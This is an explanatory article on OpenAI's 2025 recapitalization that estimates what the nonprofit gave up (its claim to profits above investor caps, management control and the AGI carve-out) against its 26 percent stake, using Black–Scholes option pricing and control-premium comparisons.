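# Whether OpenAI's nonprofit received fair value in the 2025 recapitalization

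## What the nonprofit held before October 2025 and what it holds now

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. From 2019 the charity ran its business through a for-profit company that it controlled and that capped the profits of investors and employees. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI Group, a corporation with ordinary shares, replaced that company in what OpenAI calls a recapitalization. The charity, OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit), gave up its claim to all profits above the caps and part of its control over the business. In return it received 26 percent of OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises far enough. A charity holds its assets for the public and has no owners who can agree to a bad bargain, so the exchange set off a dispute over whether the nonprofit received as much as it gave up.

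### The charity and the company beneath it

The founders filed OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation of a Non-Stock Corporation* (2015), which is a corporation without shareholders, in Delaware on 8 December 2015. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a campaign document against the restructuring, quotes the charitable purpose from the articles of incorporation: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charity's beneficiaries are therefore people in general. Delaware's attorney general represents them under state law, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

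By 2018 the board had concluded that donations would never cover the computing power and salaries the work required. In March 2019 it set up a partnership, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called the result a "capped-profit" company. The nonprofit ran the partnership as its general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners, who shared in the profits without managing the business. Each limited partner agreed to a profit cap, a limit on the total its holding could pay out, which was 100 times the investment for the first investors. The nonprofit had the right to everything above the caps. This right, called the residual claim, had no upper limit.

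Suppose, for illustration, that the holders' caps total $100 billion. If the company pays out $80 billion over its lifetime, the capped holders, who are paid first, get all of it and the nonprofit's residual claim yields nothing. If it pays out $300 billion, they get $100 billion and the nonprofit gets $200 billion. If it pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $900 billion.

In addition to its residual claim, the nonprofit held a capped stake. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, says the nonprofit received this stake in 2019 in exchange for assets it transferred to the new company, and that an independent valuation supported the price. OpenAI has never disclosed the size of the stake. Press reports in 2023 put it at about 2 percent, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring*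 (2025).

In the old company, the nonprofit's board governed the business directly, with no separate corporate board in between. The campaigners call this management-level control. The company's first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a published set of principles for carrying out the mission, and investors agreed in writing that this duty came before their returns. The company had no obligation to make a profit and could reinvest all its cash. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at a time, and only directors without one could vote on payouts to investors and employees.

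One of the nonprofit's assets was the right to govern any AGI that OpenAI built. When Microsoft became a partner in July 2019, it was to be the preferred partner for commercializing only technology short of AGI, as Fortune (2019) reported. Under this AGI carve-out, the nonprofit could have decided not to sell an AGI system at all. If OpenAI had declared that it had built AGI, Microsoft would also have lost access to OpenAI's technology, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

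### From the first plan to the closing

OpenAI said it was changing this structure to raise money, and the change took ten months to settle. Its lawyers told California that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because the company could not offer them conventional shares, and that those who did commit money had made it conditional on a prompt restructuring.

- **27 December 2024.** OpenAI announced a plan to separate the nonprofit from the business. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the company, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and with the interests of people whom the company materially affects.
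- **5 May 2025.** After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control of the PBC. The profit caps would still go.
- **11 September 2025.** Bret Taylor, the chair of the nonprofit's board, put a first public figure on the exchange. The new stake would exceed $100 billion, wrote Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*.
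- **28 October 2025.** The recapitalization closed, after both attorneys general had agreed, on conditions, not to oppose it. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and its stake stood at about $130 billion, according to Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*.

### What the nonprofit exchanged

The table lists the nonprofit's rights before and after the recapitalization. The nonprofit exchanged its earlier rights as a whole for the new ones, so items in the same row were not necessarily traded for each other. The safety committee carried over from the old structure.

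| Rights given up | Rights received or kept |
|---|---|
| Residual claim: all profits left after every capped holder has received its maximum | 26 percent of OpenAI Group, in ordinary shares |
| Capped stake: the interest that the nonprofit took for its assets in 2019 | Warrant: additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold, with expiry after 15 years |
| Management-level control: direct authority over the business, with the mission ahead of profit in every decision | Class N shares: sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, power to remove them, and a veto over certain structural changes |
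| AGI carve-out: AGI excluded from Microsoft's rights and reserved for the nonprofit to govern | Safety and Security Committee: power to require safety measures and to halt the release of a model |
| | Use of OpenAI Group's research, models and staff without charge |

The nonprofit now owns the same type of stock as the other shareholders. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the holdings at closing as 26 percent for the nonprofit, roughly 27 percent for Microsoft and 47 percent for employees and other investors. A 26 percent stake worth $130 billion implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. The nonprofit no longer has to wait for others to be paid first, since its shares gain value from the first dollar of growth. It also no longer receives everything above a threshold, and instead shares all further gains with the other holders in proportion to their stakes.

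The nonprofit now controls OpenAI Group through a separate class of stock, the Class N shares, which carry the power to appoint directors regardless of how much ordinary stock the nonprofit owns. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that it could sell its entire 26 percent and still choose the board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the decisions for which OpenAI Group needs the nonprofit's written approval, including changing the mission, selling the company or its material assets, issuing more Class N shares, and creating any new stock with a vote on directors. The nonprofit keeps these rights as long as it holds the Class N shares, and only its own board can decide to give up those shares.

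The nonprofit's power to remove directors is less exclusive than its power to appoint them. Under OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, though shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, as Not For Private Gain noted. Some accounts of the deal omit this and describe both powers as belonging to the nonprofit alone.

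The nonprofit now chooses the directors who run the business instead of running it directly. In the old company, the mission came first in every decision. OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security matters, but on other matters they balance it against shareholders' interests. Most of them also sit on the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if the release is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI Group's board only as a non-voting observer.

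Nothing directly replaced the AGI carve-out. Fortune reported at the closing that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models now runs through 2032 and includes any that reach AGI, and that an independent panel of experts must verify a claim to have reached it. The nonprofit's remaining influence over such a system comes through the safety committee and its power to choose directors.

According to a New York Times report on a later tax filing, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the nonprofit had about $140.2 billion in shares at the end of 2025 and about $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, presumably the warrant. It had started the year with about $14 million on hand. The difference between $14 million and $167 billion is not its gain from the deal, because the $14 million excludes the capped stake and residual claim it already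 owned in January 2025.

### Four valuation terms

*Fair market value* is the price on which a willing, informed buyer and seller would agree if neither were forced to trade. For example, a ticket with a one in ten chance of paying $1,000 has an average payout of $100, and a cautious buyer might offer $80 for it. If informed sellers accept that price, $80 is the fair market value, even though the ticket will end up worth either $1,000 or nothing. Fair market value depends on what people could know on the day of the sale. An owner who took $50 because a debt was due that day sold for less than fair market value, whatever the ticket later paid. The residual claim was like this ticket because it paid nothing unless the company did extremely well.

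*Dilution* is the fall in a holder's percentage when a company issues new shares to others. A holder with 26 of 100 shares owns 26 percent. If the company sells 30 new shares to someone else, the holder owns 26 of 130, or 20 percent. If the shares are worth $10 each and the new ones sell at that price, the buyer's $300 raises the company's value from $1,000 to $1,300, and the holder's shares are still worth $260. The holder will get a smaller share of future growth, but loses value today only if the new shares sell for less than they are worth. OpenAI has since filed initial paperwork for a stock market listing, which would normally involve issuing new shares.

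A *warrant* is a right to receive additional shares if a stated condition is met. For example, a warrant might cover 10 shares at a set price of $100 while the shares trade at $10. If the shares trade at $90 when the warrant expires, it is worthless. If they trade at $125, the holder gains $25 on each of the 10 shares, or $250, which the company can pay by issuing two shares. At $200, the gain is $1,000, or five shares. OpenAI's description of the nonprofit's warrant fits this pattern, in that the nonprofit receives more equity the further the share price exceeds the set price at expiry.

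A *control premium* is the extra amount that a buyer pays for shares that carry control of a company. If small lots of a company's shares sell for $10 and a buyer pays $13 each for 51 of the 100 shares in order to run it, the premium is $3 a share, or $153 in total. Buyers pay it because whoever controls a company decides what it does, whom it employs and when it pays out profits. Control usually comes with a majority of the shares, but the nonprofit's control comes from its Class N stock. The $130 billion figure is 26 percent of the company's valuation, so it includes nothing for that control. It also doesn't measure what the nonprofit lost when its management-level control became a power to appoint directors.

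### Public and unpublished documents

The legal outline of both structures is public in the 2015 certificate, OpenAI's 2019 announcement, the Charter, the memorandum with California, and Delaware's statement of no objection. The newsletter Obsolete also obtained OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation and released it with *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. The certificate authorizes about 17.9 billion common and 5.5 billion preferred shares, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a post by an incorporation service. Those totals are limits on what the company may issue, so readers cannot tell from them how many shares anyone owns.

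When the deal closed, OpenAI had not published most of the financial terms, including the full schedule of profit caps, the size of the nonprofit's old capped stake and the number of shares under the warrant. Outsiders can't calculate the point at which the nonprofit's residual claim would have begun to pay without the schedule of caps, or how much the nonprofit could recover through the warrant without the number of shares.

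Some of the control terms are also unpublished. The safety committee's authority comes from a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release. A separate contract gives the committee the right to approve OpenAI Group's safety decisions. The memorandum requires OpenAI to send that contract to California's attorney general but does not require OpenAI to publish it.

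The advisers' valuations had not been made public either. OpenAI states that independent financial advisers assisted the nonprofit's board. Aguilar and Bracy, whose coalition had pressed California to intervene, wrote in July 2026 that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. Delaware's attorney general had hired the investment bank Moelis & Company, which reviewed the deal, but the state's announcement of the outcome did not include a dollar value for either side of the exchange.

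## What the claim to profits above the caps was worth

The nonprofit's residual claim paid nothing until every capped holder had received its maximum. Valuing the claim requires the sum of those maximums and an estimate of how much OpenAI would eventually distribute. OpenAI had not published the sum when the recapitalization closed, but a figure came out in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. How much OpenAI would have distributed is still a guess. Depending on that guess and on the terms of the caps, the claim was worth anywhere from about 1 percent to more than 80 percent of the company.

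### How much each holder could receive

OpenAI negotiated a separate profit cap with each limited partner in advance, according to the 2019 announcement quoted in *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. The first investors, including the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so an investment of $10 million could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples as the work progressed and the risk fell. By 2021 Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the cap as "single digits now".

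Microsoft's cap was probably lower than 100 times, although that figure is often given for it too. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, used it in a 2024 interview, *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*. But Fortune had reported in 2019 that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. Evidence from the trial also suggests a lower cap. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the money, as GeekWire reported from the courtroom. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the figures on the stand.

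*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the 2023 agreement between OpenAI and its investors called each cap a "target redemption amount." David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert for Musk, put the sum of these amounts at $275 billion. He also said that the agreement valued the intellectual property the nonprofit had contributed at $60.8 million and set the nonprofit's own cap at $6.08 billion. That is 2.2 percent of the total, which fits the press reports of about 2 percent.

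| Capped holder | Contribution | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |
| The nonprofit's own capped stake | assets valued at $60.8 million | $6.08 billion | 100 |
| All others | no total disclosed | about $177 billion, by subtraction | varied |
| Total under the 2023 agreement | | $275 billion | |

Employees' capped interests were profit participation units, which Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* describes as a hybrid of stock and bond. Under the standard schedule in an agreement by Aestas, LLC (2023), which held the units for employees, a quarter of an employee's units vested after a year and the rest monthly over the next three years. Employees who left lost their unvested units, and they could sell vested ones only in sales that OpenAI organized or approved.

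The order in which the capped holders were paid did not affect the residual claim, because the nonprofit would be paid only after all of them.

### The yearly increase

OpenAI later changed its original caps. In 2023 The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reported that a rule change would raise the 100-times cap by 20 percent a year from 2025. For years the evidence for this came from press reports that OpenAI did not acknowledge, but the trial confirmed it, at least for Microsoft. A footnote in Smith's memo showed a 20 percent annual increase starting in 2025, and Luciano-Adams adds that the increases ran until Microsoft had received its target, with an additional adjustment for inflation.

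An unpaid ceiling of $92 billion that grows 20 percent a year doubles to $184 billion in less than four years. A cap of 100 times becomes roughly 250 times after five increases and 620 times after ten. For the nonprofit, the change worked like 20 percent interest on a debt that had to be paid before its own claim. Each year that OpenAI reinvested its cash instead of paying its holders increased the amount it would have to pay them before the nonprofit's claim began. Schizer testified in court that the increases would come out of the residual profits meant for the nonprofit.

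A right to all profits above a cap is also worth less if the people in charge can raise the cap, and OpenAI had already done so once by 2023.

### How high the caps were in total

Musk testified that OpenAI was not breaking its agreements as long as it capped investors' profits. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on this, he replied, "It depends on how high the cap is," according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). The value of the nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps also depends on how high the caps are.

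Before the trial, the best-known total came from Matt Levine, a financial columnist at Bloomberg, who estimated that the caps added up to about $272 billion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz repeats the figure in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* but omits the calculation, so his readers cannot check the multiples Levine used. Levine's total still differs from Schizer's by only about 1 percent.

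Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate was too low even when he made it, and that it also omits the money OpenAI has raised since. He doesn't give his own total, but a rough calculation shows how much could be missing. A single 20 percent increase on every holding would raise $275 billion to $330 billion. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* reports that investors in two later rounds could reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure. If their returns were capped at seven times their investment, like Microsoft's, that would add $186 billion, for a total of a little over $500 billion. The sevenfold cap is an assumption, and those investors may not have expected to hold capped interests for long.

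This correction weakens Mowshowitz's case that the recapitalization was a theft from the nonprofit, because the higher the caps were, the less the nonprofit lost by giving up its claim to profits above them.

The $92 billion figure is better supported than the $275 billion total, because it comes from Microsoft's own memo and Nadella confirmed it. The total comes from an expert hired by Musk's side, and the court never had to decide what the nonprofit had lost. Local News Matters explained before the verdict that a finding of no liability would make a ruling on damages unnecessary. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

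### The claim as a call option

Let V be the total value that OpenAI distributes and C the sum of the caps. The residual claim pays V − C if V exceeds C, and nothing otherwise. A call option, the right to buy something at a fixed price on a later date, pays in the same way.

A claim to profits above the caps is worth more when OpenAI's total profits are uncertain. Suppose the caps total $272 billion. If OpenAI were certain to distribute exactly $272 billion, the claim would be worthless. If it were equally likely to distribute nothing or $544 billion, the average distribution would still be $272 billion, but the claim would pay $272 billion half the time, for an average of $136 billion.

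The usual way to price a call option is the Black–Scholes formula:

c = V × N(d₁) − C × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(V/C) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ × √T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ × √T

- **c** is the value of the claim today.
- **V** is now the value today of everything the company will distribute, here $500 billion, the valuation at closing.
- **C** is the sum of the caps on the day of the distribution.
- **T** is the number of years until then, here 10.
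- **r** is the yearly interest rate on a safe loan, here 4 percent.
- **σ** is the volatility, which measures how widely the company's value swings in a year, here 60 percent.
- **N(x)** is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below x.
- **ln** is the natural logarithm, and **e** is its base, about 2.718.

With C at $272 billion, ln(V/C) is 0.609, (r + σ²/2) × T is 2.2, and σ × √T is 1.897, so d₁ is 1.480 and d₂ is −0.417. On the bell curve, N(d₁) is 0.931 and N(d₂) is 0.338, and e^(−rT) is 0.670. The claim is therefore worth 500 × 0.931 minus 272 × 0.670 × 0.338, or about $404 billion, which is 81 percent of the company's value.

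The table repeats the calculation for higher caps, for half the volatility, and for caps that rise 20 percent a year for the full ten years, which multiplies C by 6.2. Each entry is the claim's value as a percentage of the company's $500 billion value.

| Sum of caps today | Fixed caps, 60% volatility | Fixed caps, 30% volatility | Rising caps, 60% volatility | Rising caps, 30% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
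| $272 billion | 81% | 67% | 51% | 14% |
| $500 billion | 72% | 49% | 39% | 5% |
| $1 trillion | 61% | 28% | 27% | 1% |
| $5 trillion | 31% | 2% | 8% | under 1% |

If the caps had stayed fixed at $272 billion, the volatility assumption would hardly matter. At 4 percent interest, covering a $272 billion payment in ten years takes $182 billion today, which would leave the claim worth $318 billion, or 64 percent of the company, even with no volatility. But the caps rise, and after ten increases they reach $1.7 trillion. That is $1.1 trillion in today's money, more than twice what the whole company was worth. With rising caps, the claim has value only because OpenAI might do far better than its price implies, so the estimate depends heavily on volatility. The claim is worth 14 percent of the company at 30 percent volatility and 51 percent at 60 percent volatility.

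Even the 81 percent does not mean that the nonprofit would probably have been paid. N(d₂) is the chance, in the model, that the distribution exceeds the caps, and it is only 34 percent. The model's average outcome after ten years is about $746 billion, but its middle outcome is about $123 billion, because a few enormous successes pull up the average. The nonprofit would get nothing about two times in three and nearly everything in the rare cases that account for most of the company's value. (These are the probabilities that option pricing uses, which assume that everything grows at the safe interest rate on average. They are not forecasts.)

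### What the formula leaves out

Black–Scholes assumes that the whole value arrives on one day. OpenAI had no such day because it could keep reinvesting its cash instead of paying its holders. The nonprofit's board controlled that decision, but once the caps began to rise, reinvesting for the mission also increased what OpenAI owed other holders ahead of the nonprofit. Assuming ten years of cap increases with no payments is therefore harsh, but not absurd for a company that was still spending far more than it earned.

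The formula also treats C as independent of V, but OpenAI had to keep raising money to grow, and each new capped investor added to C. OpenAI probably would have needed several more rounds of capped investment to become valuable enough for the residual claim to be worth much.

The $500 billion is also a doubtful input. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in 2024 on the condition that it leave the nonprofit structure, so the company must have been worth somewhat less inside it. The same reasoning applies to the price at closing. Because the caps stay the same, a lower V reduces the value of the claim by a larger percentage than V itself falls.

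Black–Scholes also assumes that traders can offset the option's risk by freely buying and selling the underlying asset. No one could do that with OpenAI's shares, which rarely changed hands and only with the company's approval. A buyer would have wanted one discount because the claim would be hard to resell, and another for the chance that OpenAI would raise the caps again.

A tax filing from before the restructuring conflicts with the higher entries in the table. In it, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit had no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reports that Chan Loui took this to mean the nonprofit probably had a right to no more than half of the company's future profits. At the valuation of the time, that would have limited its share to $78.5 billion. OpenAI may have counted only the nonprofit's existing share of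 profits for tax purposes and left out a claim that might never pay. If it included that claim, the fixed-cap figures of 61 percent and above are too high.

The same article reported that valuation experts couldn't say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. Those amounts are under 1 percent and 64 percent of the company's $157 billion valuation, a range almost as wide as the table's.

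### Outcomes in the trillions

Most of the claim's value comes from cases in which OpenAI succeeds on a scale that no company has reached. In 2019 its leaders spoke as though they expected that kind of success. OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees, and that the nonprofit would own the excess. Greg Brockman, its co-founder and president, wrote that in this case "all but a fraction is returned to the world". TechCrunch was skeptical at the time and compared the offer to good terms on Martian real estate.

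These statements described what would happen if OpenAI succeeded, and included no estimate of how likely that was. They do show that the caps were meant to give the nonprofit most of the profits from an extreme success. Against caps of $275 billion, "orders of magnitude" would mean at least a hundredfold, or $27.5 trillion, of which the nonprofit would receive 99 percent. In 2019, before Microsoft had invested billions, the total owed to investors under the caps was far smaller, so OpenAI could have kept the promise with lower profits.

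Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has used standard economic models to estimate what AGI might be worth to the world. His estimates range from $1.25 quadrillion to $71 quadrillion. A quadrillion is a thousand trillion, so even the low end is around ten times what the world economy produces in a year. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* combines these estimates with Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share and values the company at $30.9 trillion. Fixed caps of $275 billion would equal less than 1 percent of that. If the caps had risen for ten years first, they would equal about 5.5 percent, still leaving more than 94 percent for the nonprofit.

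Mowshowitz, a critic of the deal, calls the $30.9 trillion calculation "deeply silly". He argues that nobody can base a valuation on such a projection, partly because each additional dollar of profit matters less as profits grow. The claim might also mean nothing if profits grew that large. OpenAI had warned investors that it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. Astral Codex Ten doubts that a company with that much power would still answer to California's attorney general, who would have to enforce the nonprofit's rights.

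A simpler reason $30.9 trillion fails as an estimate of what the claim was worth in October 2025 is that it comes with no probability. At 4 percent interest, $30.9 trillion in ten years is worth $20.7 trillion today, so a company with a 2.4 percent chance of reaching that value, and no value otherwise, would be worth $500 billion, which was OpenAI's price. Buyers at that price can't have thought the outcome much more likely, unless they wanted a far higher return for the risk.

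But the figure can't be dismissed entirely, because the claim's value depends on which possible outcomes account for the $500 billion valuation. If the valuation came entirely from a 2.4 percent chance of $30.9 trillion, the residual claim was worth over 90 percent of the company, whether or not the caps rose. If OpenAI could have been sold for a guaranteed $500 billion and the proceeds paid out at once under the 2023 caps, the claim was worth 45 percent. Mowshowitz rejects the $30.9 trillion figure but holds that most of the money OpenAI makes across its possible futures comes from profits beyond $1 trillion. The doubts about money and enforcement also apply to the investors, who received an uncapped share of the same possible futures and evidently thought it worth having.

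### What investors' dislike of the caps reveals

The caps mattered only if OpenAI did extremely well, so Obsolete inferred that investors would not have fought to remove limits they never expected to reach. Altman had given a different reason in May 2025, writing that the capped structure made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. Obsolete replied that if competition had put trillion-dollar profits out of reach, the caps would be harmless and OpenAI would have no need to drop them.

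Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, offered a rival explanation in *Profit or Purpose?*, a Chicago Booth Review podcast episode from April 2025. He argued that a limit of 100 times the investment is hardly a limit, so investors really wanted to escape the nonprofit's control. His guest, Chan Loui, said that investors who cared about the cap must expect far more than a trillion dollars, and later that she could see no reason to remove so high a cap except to get rid of the board's oversight.

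Events a few weeks later helped to separate the two explanations. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control but still dropped the caps, and the investors went along. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment when the deal closed. If the nonprofit's control had been the investors' only concern, they would have had reason to object. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the same deal weakened the nonprofit's control and gave investors ordinary shares, which are easier to sell and to list on a stock exchange. Wanting those shares could explain part of the investors' pressure, whatever they thought of the caps.

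Both arguments also wrongly assume that the cap was 100 times the investment. That was true for the first investors and the nonprofit, but not for those who had put in most of the money. Microsoft's cap was about seven times its investment, originally $92 billion, and the shares it received at closing were already worth more than that, about $135 billion. Someone who bought in at the 2024 valuation of $157 billion had more than tripled their money on paper a year later. Such an investor could plausibly reach a cap of less than ten times their investment without AGI or trillions in profit.

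Even the first investors may have been close to their cap. A reader commenting on *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, a valuation of $300 billion had already multiplied their money a hundredfold. This estimate overstates the gain, because later share issues diluted their holdings, but it puts them much nearer to the cap than Zingales supposed.

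Investors did expect that the caps might limit their returns, so they saw a real chance of profits that would have gone to the nonprofit. That expectation doesn't support a valuation in the trillions, because many investors would have reached their caps long before that.

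## What the control rights and the hold on AGI were worth

The nonprofit gave up part of its power over OpenAI as well as its claim to profits above the caps. A year before the deal closed, Fortune (2024) listed the value of that power among the open questions about a restructuring. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI's first plan offered the nonprofit shares only for its "current economic interest" in the company and nothing for that power. By the standards of ordinary takeovers, full control of a $500 billion company would be worth roughly $100 billion to $150 billion. The nonprofit lost much less than full control, but no amount of money could buy back some of what it lost.

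### Control before and after the deal

Under the old structure, the company's operating agreement required its directors to put the mission first. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have no such duty unless the certificate of incorporation adds one, as Not For Private Gain warned in May 2025. The attorneys general got that duty added only for safety and security decisions.

| Matter | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
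|---|---|---|
| Running the business | The nonprofit's board managed the company and put the mission first | OpenAI Group's directors manage it and balance the mission against shareholders' interests |
| Appointing directors | The company had no separate board | The nonprofit alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors |
| Removing directors | The company had no separate board | The nonprofit can remove directors; two-thirds of shareholders can too, but holders other than the nonprofit can remove at most a third of the board in twelve months |
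| Chief executive | The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive | OpenAI Group's board decides, and the nonprofit can only replace directors |
| Safety and security | The nonprofit's board had the final say | Directors may consider only the mission; the nonprofit's safety committee has a right of approval and can halt a release |
| Sale of the company, change of mission, new voting stock | The nonprofit's board had the final say | OpenAI Group needs the nonprofit's written approval |
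| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No right beyond the safety and appointment powers |
| Promise to stop competing and assist a safer project that is close to AGI | In the Charter, which came before investors' returns | Still in the Charter, but not in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation |

The change also affected state oversight. The attorneys general supervise charities, so they could once question any business decision the nonprofit's board made. They can now question how the nonprofit appoints directors and handles safety, and whether OpenAI keeps the 20 commitments it made to them. Not For Private Gain considers this oversight narrower but possibly more active, because OpenAI must now meet with the attorneys general regularly.

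Shareholders will find it hard to remove directors while the nonprofit keeps its stake. If every ordinary share has one vote and the nonprofit votes against a removal, the other shareholders hold 74 percent of the votes and need 66.7 percent, so about 90 percent of their votes must favor removal. If dilution or sales cut the nonprofit's stake to 15 percent, 78 percent of the other shareholders' votes would be enough. Aguilar and Bracy are right that the nonprofit could sell all its equity and still appoint the board, but it would lose most of its protection against removals.

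### Takeover premiums

A control premium is one way to price what the nonprofit lost. Buyers usually pay 20 to 30 percent extra for control and sometimes as much as 70 percent, according to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*. On a $300 billion company, a premium of 20 to 70 percent would be $60 billion to $210 billion.

*The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports Mowshowitz's view that control alone entitled the nonprofit to 20 to 40 percent of OpenAI Group, before any payment for profits above the caps. He bases this on the control premium, which is a percentage added to a share price. The same percentage of the whole company is a larger amount. If control makes up 40 percent of a $500 billion company, the rest is worth $300 billion, and the $200 billion for control is a 67 percent premium. If control makes up 20 percent, the premium is 25 percent. Mowshowitz's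 range therefore runs from an ordinary takeover premium to almost the highest that Obsolete gives.

The table applies these percentages to the $500 billion valuation at closing. It shows how much of the nonprofit's $130 billion stake would be left to pay for its other rights if it had sold all its control, and if it had sold half. The table excludes the warrant.

| Control as a percentage of $500 billion | Price of all control | Left from $130 billion | Price of half | Left from $130 billion |
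|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100 billion | $30 billion | $50 billion | $80 billion |
| 30% | $150 billion | $20 billion short | $75 billion | $55 billion |
| 40% | $200 billion | $70 billion short | $100 billion | $30 billion |

If full control was worth 30 percent of the company and the nonprofit sold all of it, its entire stake would have been worth less than the control it gave up, and it would have received nothing for its profit rights. If full control was worth 20 percent and the nonprofit sold half, $80 billion of its stake would remain to pay for the residual claim. With caps that start at $272 billion and rise, the option formula values that claim at 14 percent of the company ($70 billion) if volatility is low and 51 percent ($255 billion) if it is high. The $80 billion would cover the low value but fall far short of the high one.

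The one-half figure is an assumption, and it may be too high. A takeover buyer pays mainly for the power to choose the board. The nonprofit kept that power, and no other shareholder can appoint a director.

A takeover premium is also a poor measure of what control was worth to a charity. Buyers pay it because they expect to make the company more profitable or to combine it with their own business. The nonprofit's control served its mission by allowing the company to accept less profit. The nonprofit has lost the power to require this on issues other than safety and security. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of a decision in which commercial interests could now conflict with the mission.

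### What investors would pay to end a veto

Shares are worth less if a charity's board can refuse profitable business, so investors should be willing to pay to end that power, up to the amount their own shares would gain. Suppose that ending the old form of control raised OpenAI's value from $450 billion to $500 billion. The nonprofit's 26 percent stake would gain $13 billion, so the other holders would pay at most the remaining $37 billion.

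No known transaction shows what the real gain was. Obsolete reported that investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not finish converting to a for-profit within two years. They clearly cared about the structure, but the condition covered the profit caps as well as control. OpenAI's letter to California is just as hard to interpret. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* cites it as evidence that nonprofit governance drove investors away, but in the letter OpenAI blamed the lack of conventional shares.

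Later events suggest that investors would not have paid much for the nonprofit's control rights. They accepted a deal that left the nonprofit in charge of appointments, and OpenAI's stock market listing could value it at as much as $1 trillion. Aguilar and Bracy warn buyers that the company still has public obligations that its competitors don't. If buyers accept that warning and still pay that price, they probably don't expect the nonprofit to interfere.

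A weakness of this method is that the price depends on how often investors expected the board to use its veto. They would pay nothing to remove a veto that they were sure the board would never use. A low price may therefore reflect how timid they thought the board was, even if its legal rights were strong.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Chan Loui in 2024, argued that the nonprofit should keep control if the least it should accept is more than the most buyers would pay. He also thought any payment should reflect what OpenAI would be worth once free of the nonprofit, because the buyers would be getting that company.

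### The cost of replacing control

The nonprofit's minimum price depends on what it would cost to get the same influence another way. Some of its old powers have fairly cheap substitutes. Not For Private Gain suggested that a nonprofit in control of AGI could have offered people subsidized access, and it could now do much the same by paying OpenAI Group for that access. The letter also suggested that the nonprofit could have transferred control of AGI to a government body, which it can't achieve with a grant.

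The nonprofit could also try to buy the company back. Going from 26 percent to half of the ordinary shares would cost $120 billion at the closing price, nearly the whole value of its current stake, or $156 billion with a 30 percent premium. The nonprofit would still have to change the certificate of incorporation to put the mission first in every decision, and the remaining shareholders would probably object. Buying out all the other shareholders would cost $370 billion in total, before any premium.

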